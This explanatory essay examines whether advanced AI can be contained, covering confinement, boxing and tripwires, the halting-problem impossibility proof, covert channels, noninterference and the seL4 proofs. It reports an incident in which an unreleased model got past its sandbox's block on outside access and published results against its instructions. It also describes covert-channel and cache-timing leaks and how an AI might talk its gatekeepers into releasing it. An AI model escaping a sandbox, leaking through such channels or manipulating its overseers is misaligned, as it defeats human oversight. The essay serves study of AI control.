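# Is containing advanced AI a coherent goal? Degrees of containment and the choice between releasing models and locking them up

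## What does it mean to contain an AI system?

Containing an AI system means keeping the system, or its effects, within stated limits by means that do not depend on its good behaviour. Examples include a locked server room, software that stops a program from opening network connections, and a rule that a person must approve every payment. The idea comes from computer security in the 1970s. In the 2010s it spread to writing about machines that might one day outthink people, and by 2026 it was a practical concern for companies whose models work for hours or days with little supervision. The word has since picked up several meanings, and some of the disagreement over whether anyone can contain AI seems to come from people using it differently.

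Writers on AI safety usually contrast containment with alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) suggests that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align. The contrast with containment still holds despite this disagreement. Developers align a model mostly in training, by shaping how it tends to behave. *Position* (2026), a paper on controllability, points out that this training does not by itself give anyone an authoritative way to stop or constrain the system once it is running. Containment is for cases where the training has not worked, or where nobody can tell whether it has. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares containment to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when operators lose active control, whatever the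 reactor is doing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also treats the two as separate, listing monitoring, alignment and containment side by side.

### What there is to contain

Several different things go by the name of "the AI", and a measure that holds one of them may do nothing about the rest.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model, so containing the weights mostly means preventing theft. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download and the developer cannot later recall.

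Weights do nothing until a computer loads them. The running instance then uses memory and processors and exchanges data with other programs. The standard way to contain it is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes sandboxing as giving a program a limited view of the machine it runs on, so that it can reach only what somebody has explicitly allowed. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, note that researchers also use the word for simulators, digital replicas of physical equipment and supervised trials, while regulators use it for schemes that let firms try out products under official oversight. A company's statement that it tested its model "in a sandbox" is therefore not very informative about how strict the barrier was.

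The tools and permissions given to a running instance affect what it can do. A model that only produces text can do little directly. It becomes an agent when it is connected to a web browser, a command line or a bank account and allowed to take many steps towards a goal with little human input. Limits can also be set in the software that passes the model's requests to those tools. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which users can run in modes ranging from full autonomy to approval of every tool call. Two firms can also run the same model and contain it quite differently. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's computer-use tool leaves customers to supply the sandbox, while OpenAI includes an isolated environment in its kit for building agents.

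A model can also affect the world through people who read its answers and act on them. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about confined AI systems that can only answer questions, warns that such a system could still manipulate people, or that they might come to depend on it. A sandbox can't prevent either, because the system is designed to let its answers out.

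Release concerns who may use a model and in what form, while access concerns what the running model can read, change or contact. The two often widen or narrow together, but an unreleased model is not necessarily contained. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an example. During limited internal use, the company set an unreleased model to work on a public benchmark and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model got past the sandbox's block on outside access and also uploaded the results to the benchmark's public code repository. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but several participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. So had Opus 4.7, a model from a rival company, while a third firm was testing it on the same benchmark. The public could not use OpenAI's model at any point, yet the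 model had wider access than the company intended. By contrast, a chatbot with millions of users and no tools is widely released but has little access.

### Confinement, from 1973

The oldest version of the idea concerns ordinary computer programs rather than AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, for example to calculate a tax bill. If the program gets the sum wrong, the customer at least has the wrong answer as evidence, but if it passes the figures to its owner, there will generally be no sign of the leak. Lampson used the term "confinement" for preventing such leaks by constraining a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

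Preventing a program from leaking its customer's data is hard, even for short programs. A program with a memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can also write the data to a file, send it in a message, or hide a few bits of it in the bill. Lampson also described covert channels, which are paths that nobody built to carry information, such as the load the program puts on the machine. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson judged this impractical, because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak data. The workable rule lets a confined program call other programs if each of them is also confined or is trusted. The customer therefore always has to trust something, typically the operating system, and the confinement is only as reliable as what the customer trusts.

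Lampson wanted rules that would hold for an arbitrary program, including one written to defeat them, and AI containment takes the same approach. Moon and Varshney treat the model as a black box that may request any action its interface allows, and prove mathematically that the surrounding software lets through only the effects that a stated policy permits. The proof holds regardless of the model's character, provided that every effect on the outside world passes through that one interface. It does not cover faults in the underlying operating system or hardware.

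Lampson's idea of confinement fits AI badly in two respects. In his account, the adversary is the program's owner, who uses the program as an instrument, whereas writers on AI worry that the program itself may be the adversary, with no human accomplice. Lampson was also concerned only with secrets, so a program could give its customer a ruinous answer and still count as perfectly confined.

Lampson's remark that "being confined is not an intrinsic property of a program" matters more than any of the rules in his note. Confinement is a constraint that somebody imposes when the program runs. The same is true for an AI model, but people forget this when they ask whether a model "is contained", as if containment were a property of the model like its size.

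### Boxing and its neighbours

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known catalogue of ways to restrain AI. It divides methods for controlling a very capable AI into motivation selection, which shapes the system's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. John Danaher explains the four main types of capability control in a summary for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics.

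Boxing is the kind of containment most people picture. Developers put the AI inside a barrier that limits its interaction with the outside world. The barrier can be physical, with no robot arms and perhaps a metal cage to block radio signals, or it can be informational. In the extreme informational case, the system receives typed questions and can reply only "yes" or "no". Bostrom doubts that isolation can ever be perfect, because a human has to oversee the barrier and a clever system might manipulate that person.

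Incentive methods leave the AI able to misbehave but arrange its environment so that misbehaving is against its interests. In Bostrom's most detailed version, the AI's only final goal is to receive certain secret strings of numbers, which its developers generate in advance, store securely, and destroy if the AI tries to seize them. The first string carries 99% of all the value the AI could ever obtain, the next carries 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI believes that defecting always brings at least a 2% risk of losing the next string, and cooperating less than 1%. Then it cooperates, because everything after the next string is worth at most 1% of the total, so it has little to gain from a long-term plot. Danaher passes on some doubts: the AI may distrust the people who hand out the strings and take drastic precautions against them, and those people may be unable to judge the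 quality of its work. A more basic difficulty, which Danaher touches on in saying that incentives overlap with motivation selection, is that the scheme works only if the AI values the strings and nothing else. Giving an AI exactly the intended goal is the alignment problem again. Incentives therefore barely qualify as containment under a definition that rules out relying on good behaviour.

Stunting means weakening the system by giving it slower hardware, less memory, or data from only one narrow field. Bostrom worries that too much stunting would leave the software unintelligent, while too little would leave it able to overcome its handicaps. Restricting data is an especially doubtful method, since a sufficiently capable system might infer a great deal about the world from a seemingly narrow set of facts.

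Tripwires are detectors that trigger a shutdown. They can watch for abilities that grow past a threshold, suspicious changes in the system's internal processing, or behaviour such as an attempt to communicate past the barrier. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, adds that developers might run such tests without the system's knowledge and plant "honey pots", tempting opportunities that would expose a dangerous AI. A tripwire does not restrain the system until it fires. It limits how long a breach lasts, but only if shutdown is still possible and the developers have not grown tired of false alarms.

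Containment covers much more than "boxing," though people often use the two terms as synonyms. For example, a weakened model on an open network is under capability control even though it isn't boxed.

### A power over technologies

In politics, containment has a much larger meaning, in which society has to contain a whole technology. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made containment the theme of *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. The book's glossary defines it as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The "containment problem" is the tendency of technologies to spread widely and to have effects that nobody can predict or control.

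Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) notes that "containment" once named American policy towards the Soviet Union and that most people now associate the word with nuclear power. Both uses suggest a wall around something hostile or poisonous. Suleyman's own example of success is passenger aircraft, which he told Axios are "unbelievably safe" thanks to extremely strict licensing. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an excerpt from the book, he describes containment as a set of guardrails made of interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms. He rejects the picture of a "magic box" except in extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. He also thinks containment has to come before every other question about a technology, which is a claim about priorities rather than about what the word means.

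AI can be contained in this sense without being contained in the engineering sense, and vice versa. If every laboratory's sandboxes held while the knowledge of how to build dangerous models spread to anybody with enough computers, engineers would report success and Suleyman would report failure. If sandboxes leaked in a country whose government could close every data centre within the hour, the technology would be contained in Suleyman's sense, but the individual systems would not be. Arguing that sandboxes are pointless because "nobody can contain AI", meaning that the technology will spread, confuses the two senses.

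Emergency planners also use "containment" to mean stopping an incident that is already under way. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the word this way, for steps that mainly target the infrastructure the runaway system needs. These steps can succeed even if the system survives, as long as it can no longer operate freely. Containment in the sandbox sense has already failed by about the time they begin.

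### The narrower word and the wider one

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) treats confinement as one kind of containment. Confinement covers restrictions that developers build into an AI's own hardware or software. Containment is any measure that restricts the AI's ability to affect the rest of the world, so it also includes "AI enforcement", where other AI systems hold the dangerous one in check, and whatever the rest of society does from outside. Barrett and Baum add in a footnote that confinement does not necessarily increase safety, since some writers believe an AI might, under certain conditions, be safer if it is connected to the world.

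Under their definition, a measure counts as containment if it stops the AI from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom defines as a lead big enough for complete world domination. That threshold suits their purpose, which is to diagram the routes to global catastrophe, but it is far too weak as a general standard. An AI that stole all the money in Europe's banks without taking over the world would still count as contained. The distinction between confinement and containment does not depend on the threshold. Confinement covers the technical restrictions in the system and the machines it runs on, and containment adds guards, procedures, laws and other outside measures.

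*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) is the fullest early technical account of containment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human-level ability or more across the board. Babcock and colleagues describe containment as preventing the AGI from tampering with its environment without authorization, and maintaining the integrity of what researchers observe of it during tests. The second condition is new, and it matters because a container that keeps the system in but lets it falsify its own test results would be of little use. Babcock and colleagues had in mind a laboratory trying to find out what it has built, and they saw that the tests needed to show whether the system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

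In their account, an AI system can escape without malice. They give the example of a program trained to get a high score at *Super Mario Brothers*, which exploits a bug in the game, then a flaw in the software running the game, and ends up loose on a server because the score kept going up. OpenAI's 2026 incident was somewhat similar, in that the model followed the benchmark's instructions to publish results instead of the user's instructions.

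They set out six requirements for a container:

- It should prevent unintended input and output channels. That excludes internet access, and also radio interference, deleted files still readable on a disk, and anything stored from one test to the next.
- It should protect logs and debugging information, so that researchers who inspect the system see the computation it actually performed.
- It should enable reliable checks, including tripwires that the system can neither remove nor examine in detail.
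- It should make runs reproducible. The same inputs should give the same result, so that researchers can replay odd behaviour and study it.
- It should support a secure reset that returns the hardware to a pristine state after each test.
- It should isolate tests from one another, so that experiments on shared machines cannot communicate.

Disconnecting the computer from every network helps with the channels but does not protect the integrity of the results or the hardware. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no available software met all six requirements, though they believed developers could build such software largely from existing parts. They also sorted mechanisms into light, medium and heavy by how much each burdens the developer. They noted that a container supplies only the mechanism. People still have to decide whom the AGI may talk to, and people are a weak point. In role-playing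 experiments, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI and talked others into letting him out, although they stood to lose money by it.

### Five things to state

Calling an AI system "contained" means little unless we state what is held, behind which boundary, against whose efforts, for how long, and how reliably. Watchmakers similarly state a depth when they call a watch waterproof, because a watch that survives rain may not survive a dive.

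The sandbox in the OpenAI incident shows why each of these matters. It was meant to limit a running model's contact with the outside, and did not cover the model's weights or its influence on the staff who read its output. The boundary was a set of technical restrictions on external access. The instruction to post only to Slack was a request, not part of that boundary. The restrictions had been enough for earlier models, which stopped trying when they met an obstacle, but they held the new one for only about an hour. The claim "our sandbox contains our models" would therefore have stopped being true with the new model, quite possibly without any change to the sandbox.

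Speakers probably leave out "against whose efforts" most often. The opponent might be the model, a thief after the weights, a user trying to talk the model into something forbidden, or an employee tired of the restrictions. Physical security around the weights does not stop a subscriber from misusing the model. Babcock and colleagues set a demanding standard, asking for a container that stays secure even if the system is significantly more intelligent than its makers expected.

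Moon and Varshney describe three levels of reliability. An empirical guarantee covers only the cases that somebody has tested, a distributional one covers a specified range of inputs, and a universal one covers every action the system could request. They put ordinary sandboxes in the empirical class, so the fact that a system has never escaped from one doesn't show that the sandbox would stop a new kind of attempt. Lampson had already allowed for imperfect containment, suggesting that a customer who could accept some leakage might cap the amount and save the expense of stopping it all.

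This list of five is a synthesis of the works discussed here, none of which sets it out in this form. The closest is Singh and colleagues' model of a sandbox, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). U is the system under test, E the environment around it, B the boundary, C the inputs that the experimenters control, M the monitors, I the means of intervening, A the records that survive, and R the residual risk. U and B correspond to the thing held and the boundary, and R overlaps with reliability. The model has no term for the adversary or the time limit, although the paper treats attackers in a separate threat model. Its purpose is also narrower, because Singh and colleagues want to know which claims about deployment an experiment can support, while a claim that something is contained may also concern a system already in use.

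Older industries already state the conditions under which they claim a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Colleagues who share a laboratory can mostly leave the conditions unstated, but a sentence like "The model is contained" may mean almost nothing in a press release, even if it was precise at an engineers' meeting.

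### One model, three answers

Suppose, as an ordinary example, that a company sells a programming assistant by subscription. The model runs on the company's servers, and the agent works on the customer's computer.

| What is held | Behind which boundary | Against whose efforts | For how long | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Encrypted storage; two employees must approve any copy | Outside thieves and a single dishonest employee | As long as the model is worth stealing | Hired testers have failed to get a copy |
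| The agent's actions | A sandbox around one project folder; anything else needs the user's approval | The model's own mistakes, and hostile text in files it reads | Each working session | Good inside the folder; unknown once the user approves a command |
| Influence on the user | None, apart from a filter that refuses a few subjects | Nobody in particular | No limit set | Not measured |

The weights are contained against the opponents named in the table, which do not include a foreign intelligence service. To claim containment against one, the company would need a different entry and probably a different building. The agent's actions are partly contained. The boundary works without human help inside the folder, but actions beyond it depend on what a busy person approves. The model's influence on its users is not contained in any useful sense. It can confidently recommend a careless design,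 and the user can adopt it, without any technical boundary failing. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and deception outside what their method can guarantee because a boundary can check which action a system takes but not whether a sentence is honest.

The rows also affect one another. If the company published the weights, anyone could download the model and run it without the sandbox, using whatever tools they liked. The approval step in the middle row depends on the user's judgement, which the bottom row leaves open to influence. A model that can persuade its user that a command is harmless can get permissions that the sandbox would otherwise have refused, and the record will show that the user approved them.

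## Can containment ever be complete?

The company with the programming assistant could close some of the gaps in its containment by spending more, but it is harder to say whether anyone could close all of them. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical proof that nobody can, at least for a machine far more intelligent than any human. A press release from the Max Planck Society, one of the institutions involved, put the result more broadly under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof appears to be correct, but it covers much less than either title suggests.

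### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D and can act on the world. They call the machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs two procedures. Harm(R, D) returns true if the run would harm humans and false otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns true and allows it otherwise. Control is trivial once Harm exists, so the proof concerns Harm.

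It relies on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can take any program and any input and always tell correctly which will happen. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and gives the right answer for every program and every input.
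2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, carries out an instruction called HarmHumans().
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it runs, because it is a pure computation with no connection to the outside. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T halts on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is true, T halts. If it is false, T runs forever.
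5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply reasoning about programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program and that at least one of its instructions harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, traces the core of this argument to a proof that predates the debate about AI. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice showed that no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given property of behaviour. Such properties include being safe and computing whether a number is prime.

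### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones, and some of those are easy to predict, such as a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but people can still prove particular theorems, such as Pythagoras'. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar concession about the "busy beaver", another undecidable problem, which concerns how much a simple machine can write before it stops. The problem can still be solved for machines of a given size, although the method has to become more complex without limit as the machines grow.

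They answer that mathematical checking works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. For that, they think it would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. CSER replies that developers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, and this does not make people unpredictable in principle. CSER seems right that being able to run any program is different from running programs at random. But it also admits that a complex AI may be unpredictable in practice, for reasons unrelated to Turing.

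The proof also concerns a perfect checker, one that always gives an answer and never approves a harmful program or rejects a safe one. Suppose instead that a checker runs each program in isolation for up to a million steps. It approves the program if it finishes in that time without reaching a harmful instruction, and rejects everything else. As long as the checker can recognise harmful instructions, it never approves a harmful program, but it rejects every safe program that needs more than a million steps. Alfonseca and colleagues would not count this as containment, because their definition requires harmless runs to go ahead. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the same paper, called containment impossible without qualification. The published version calls "total containment" impossible, and accepts that approximate methods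 might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. It does not mention that all the errors could be rejections of safe programs.

Another way round the result is to build safety into the system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, but show that developers can assemble an unlimited number of provably compliant ones from proven parts. Their simplest design puts a filter after the model. A judge program checks each input and output, and if they fail, the system returns a default answer that is known to pass. This works with any model that always finishes, which developers can guarantee by cutting off the output after a fixed number of steps. If they run the model in a loop, as they do with an agent, they must also limit the number of rounds to keep the guarantee.

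Computer scientists often object to halting arguments on the grounds that real computers have finite memory, so in theory someone could check all of a machine's possible states. Melo and colleagues reply that a single megabit of memory already allows about 2^1,000,000 states, and that the checking computer would have to be much bigger than the one it checks. They would rather limit the system to about 2^80 steps and have it end in one of a few dozen final states that human specialists can examine.

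The hard part of building the filter is getting it to recognize harm. A program can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether a piece of advice will hurt someone next year. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues leaves out this difficulty by representing harm as a single instruction, HarmHumans(). If harm were labelled this way, a guard could block the instruction whenever a program tried to use it, without predicting anything. In reality, the same instruction can send a birthday greeting or a forged order to a bank. Recognizing harm would be a problem even if the halting problem were solvable.

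The 2021 paper defines containment as preventing harm, so it isn't really about escape, despite its title. It introduces the theorem by supposing that somebody has already contained a superintelligence perfectly and that experts are testing it to find out whether they can safely let it out. Even the proof depends on isolation, since step 3 assumes that T is harmless while cut off from the world. If the proof is right, no general test can tell us which machines are safe to release, but the proof doesn't rule out keeping a machine sealed.

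### Leaks

Sealing a machine perfectly is also hard in practice, because a covert channel needs only something that the confined program can affect and an outsider can measure. For example, some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. Lampson showed that on such a system, a program can send a bit just by opening or closing a file, without writing anything. A program can also signal through the load it puts on the machine. This channel is noisier because other programs affect the load too, but noise only slows the message down. With suitable coding, the message gets through reliably as long as the program has any effect on the load.

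To remove the effect, the customer has to decide in advance everything the program will put into the channel, and the operating system has to enforce the decision. The operating system might slow the program down or add pointless disk activity, so that an observer sees the same pattern whatever the data. This takes extra computing resources and works only for channels somebody has noticed. Lampson thought the channels in a system were surprisingly numerous but finite, and doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all if the system was even moderately complex. Engineers can usually reduce the capacity of covert channels a great deal, but seldom to zero, and they can't be sure they have found every channel.

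How much a small leak matters depends on the size of the secret. A program that leaks one bit per second would leak a typical 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes. Leaking a terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 250,000 years.

| Secret | Size in bits | Time to leak at one bit per second | Leak rate at which it would take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 second | One bit a year |
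| An encryption key | 256 | About 4 minutes | One bit every 34 hours |
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | 24,000 | Under 7 hours | One bit every 22 minutes |
| A terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | About 250,000 years | About 250,000 bits a second |

If the machine leaks even one bit per second, it doesn't keep its keys secret, but a leak that slow barely weakens the claim that nobody can copy the weights through it. A company that only needs to stop the weights from being copied that way has no reason to pay for removing the last bit per second.

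The weights could leak much faster if the company runs many copies of the model. If 100,000 copies each leaked a different part of the weights at one bit per second, the whole terabyte would be out in about two and a half years. And if a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, and the key that leaks in four minutes decrypts it, the thief has the weights as well.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference, which allows no leak at all. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This definition is probably the best reason to think that containment can be a yes-or-no property.

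To state this exactly, they describe a computer as a machine that moves from state to state as users give it commands. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w*. For a group of users *G*, let P_G(*w*) be the sequence that remains after deleting every command that came from *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with a group *H* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

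out(*w*, *u*) = out(P_G(*w*), *u*).

Suppose that Alice writes a file, Bob lists his own files, and Alice deletes hers. If Bob would see the same list without Alice's commands, and removing her commands from any other sequence would also leave what he sees unchanged, Alice does not interfere with Bob. One sequence in which her commands change anything on Bob's screen is enough to refute the claim. A "user" can also be a program, so *G* could be an AI model and *H* everybody outside its container.

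According to lecture notes from Purdue University, noninterference improves on the Bell–LaPadula rules, an older scheme that controls who may read and write which files, because those rules do not stop covert channels. But the notes also use the example of a stream cipher to suggest that noninterference may be too strict. An encrypted message changes when the secret inside it changes, so sending it over a public line counts as interference, even if nobody without the key can learn anything from it.

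If noninterference held between a model and everyone outside, nobody could read its answers. The philosopher David Chalmers raised this problem for "leakproof" systems. Goguen and Meseguer's definition can avoid it because a policy can restrict some commands and not others, and permission to send information need not pass along a chain. For example, a policy could let the model write to a reviewer and the reviewer write to the public, while forbidding the model to write to the public directly. Enforcing that policy would guarantee that everything the model sends to the public goes through the reviewer, but the reviewer might still check it carelessly.

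Goguen and Meseguer's function covers only the outputs included in their model of the machine. They note that users can presumably get information in other ways, but do not try to describe these. They divide the work into four stages: finding out what security a community needs, writing this down as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement, which is the only purely mathematical stage.

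### The seL4 proof

A proof about a simplified design can be worthless if the real code has a bug. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues gave what they believed was the first complete proof of this kind for the actual code of a general-purpose microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that decides which program may use which part of the machine. The seL4 kernel has 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer program checked every step of the proof.

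The kernel divides the machine into partitions, and a policy states which partition may send information to which. Murray and colleagues proved a variant of noninterference called nonleakage. If two possible states of the machine agree on a partition's contents, the scheduler, and every partition that the policy permits to send it information over the next *n* steps, then the partition's contents must still match after those steps, whatever secrets the other partitions hold. This is slightly weaker than the 1982 definition, because a partition may learn how many steps the others have taken. The kernel switches between partitions on a fixed timetable, so that number reveals nothing about what they did.

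Murray and colleagues proved nonleakage for an abstract specification of the kernel, which is much easier to reason about than the C code. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the C code does only what the specification allows, so nonleakage also holds for the code. They found no leaks that required changes to the kernel's code, but they had to forbid several features between partitions. One of these, for example, could in some cases let a partition notice when another deleted a permission.

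The proof assumes that, once the system has started, every program outside the kernel is malicious, works with all the others, and has complete information about the code and configuration of the whole system. The theorem holds even if those programs are superintelligent, provided that the assumptions about the machine are true.

There are quite a few of these assumptions:

- The hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code all work correctly.
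- The machine has a single processor.
- No device reads or writes memory directly without going through the processor.
- Devices cannot interrupt the partitions, so programs have to keep checking whether a device needs attention.
- Whoever set up the partitions followed the stated rules.

The kernel's developers have since removed some of these assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output for some types of processor. The proofs still assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.

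The biggest exception is timing, which NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind the proof, mentioned even in a one-slide summary. In the 2013 version, a program could run slightly past the end of its turn by calling the kernel at the last moment, and another partition might detect the delay. The processor's cache, a small fast memory that partitions share, is a harder problem. When one program uses part of the memory, it changes what is in the cache. Another program can then detect that some of its own memory has become slower to access and infer which part the first one used, as *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) illustrates. Kernel developers have built defences called time protection, but proving that they work means extending the old proofs. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) explains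 that this includes showing that the C code touches only memory addresses in the right partition. The verification was still in progress when *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) gave an update in September 2026.

Murray and colleagues proved that if the machine behaves like their model, no program can leak information between partitions against the policy. People have to test and inspect the machine to find out whether it does. It is known to differ from the model in one respect, because the proof assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow, and the developers write, "We know this not to be the case." They add that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute", and that a cosmic ray that changes a bit of memory can make the proof's predictions fail.

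The proof is still very valuable. An attacker cannot leak a stored secret through a bug in those 8,830 lines unless one of the assumptions is false, so inspectors can concentrate on the assumptions. Ordinary virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer in software, usually have no such proof, and Schneier (2026) warns in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an off-the-shelf one will not hold a capable agent. Containment can be complete in a model of a machine, but for the machine itself the proof is strong evidence that certain leaks are absent, and people still have to look for the others.

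### Yampolskiy's case

Roman Yampolskiy, one of the three computer scientists who drew up the six requirements for a container, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. He points out that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem has a solution. He also thinks safety researchers should judge their methods by the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because technology will eventually produce one and people will get only one chance to deal with it. In his view, boxes and similar restraints are at best temporary, and the most anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", which will never be 100% safe. He argues that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human extinction is possible.

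Yampolskiy uses "control" to mean that humanity stays safely in charge while benefiting from a superior intelligence. This requires more than containment, because a machine sealed in a vault forever would be contained but would benefit nobody. His conclusion could therefore be right even if containment were possible.

Some of the argument also proves less than he needs. A problem isn't proven unsolvable just because nobody has proven it solvable. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. We also can't infer much about easier cases from failure in the worst case, even though a solution to the worst case would probably cover them. Yampolskiy accepts that a noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable, and every AI system in use today lies somewhere between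 that program and a self-improving superintelligence.

The best reply is that partial safety is still worth having. Extinction either happens or doesn't, but its probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and a barrier that reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% is extremely valuable. For this reason, a thesis by Haider accepts that absolute control is unattainable and recommends containment with a small error rate, although some people may not want to call that containment.

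Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when the barrier has to last a long time. If a system has a 1% chance of escaping each year, and one escape is fatal, the chance of disaster over a century is about 63%. At 0.01% a year, it is about 1%. Whether a yearly risk is acceptable therefore depends on how long containment must last, and nobody can measure that risk for a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Tests on weaker systems may be a poor guide, because a more capable system could find leaks that the weaker ones missed.

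## Can a system be contained and still be useful?

A perfectly contained AI could be worthless. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the extreme example of burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. The AI inside would be "safe, but useless". People build AI to change things, such as how doctors treat cancer, and any output that can improve things might also cause harm. If that is right, making a contained AI more useful always makes it less safe.

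### Three versions of the dilemma

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early case against containment at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called confining superhuman machines "intrinsically impractical". He was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine such machines, physically or with built-in rules, and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get ten years of thought in about five minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" that also happened to lead to freedom. He thought rules would fail for a different reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly inferior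 to unrestricted ones, and competition would favour the dangerous models.

Speed probably helps the prisoner less than Vinge suggests. The masters still read at their own pace, so faster thinking does not get more messages read, although it lets the prisoner choose each one more carefully. Whether a well-chosen message is enough to free the prisoner depends on what the masters are willing to do in response.

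In 2010, David Chalmers considered the more careful arrangement of building AI inside a simulated world that nothing can leak out of. He concluded that a truly leakproof version is impossible, or at least pointless, since observing the system lets information out. Developers would also have to keep information from getting in, because a system that understands human psychology could work out how to persuade its observers to release it. That rules out conversation and human writing, which is what today's language models mainly learn from. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. He still recommended studying earlier systems in virtual worlds before allowing limited communication and, later, wider access.

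The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, through whom people hope to get miraculous new technology. Because nobody could have invented that technology without the AI, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. The AI doesn't need to trick her into letting it out, because she is already carrying out its plans.

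Alice's case is harder to answer than Vinge's, but it depends on her following instructions that she cannot check. Miraculous technology may require that, but not everything worth having does. The supplement also relies on the claim that an AI can use any channel through which it can affect the world to do things people dislike. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much harm a given channel allows. For example, a faulty thermostat can make a house dangerously cold, but it can't empty the owner's bank account.

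### The AI-box experiments

People who propose boxes often add that they would refuse to let the AI out. In 2002, Yudkowsky began testing this with a role-playing game. One player plays a superintelligent AI and the other plays its gatekeeper. They type messages to each other for at least two hours, and the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. The AI player can make promises and threats within the story but can't offer real-world bribes. Both players keep the conversation secret and announce only the result.

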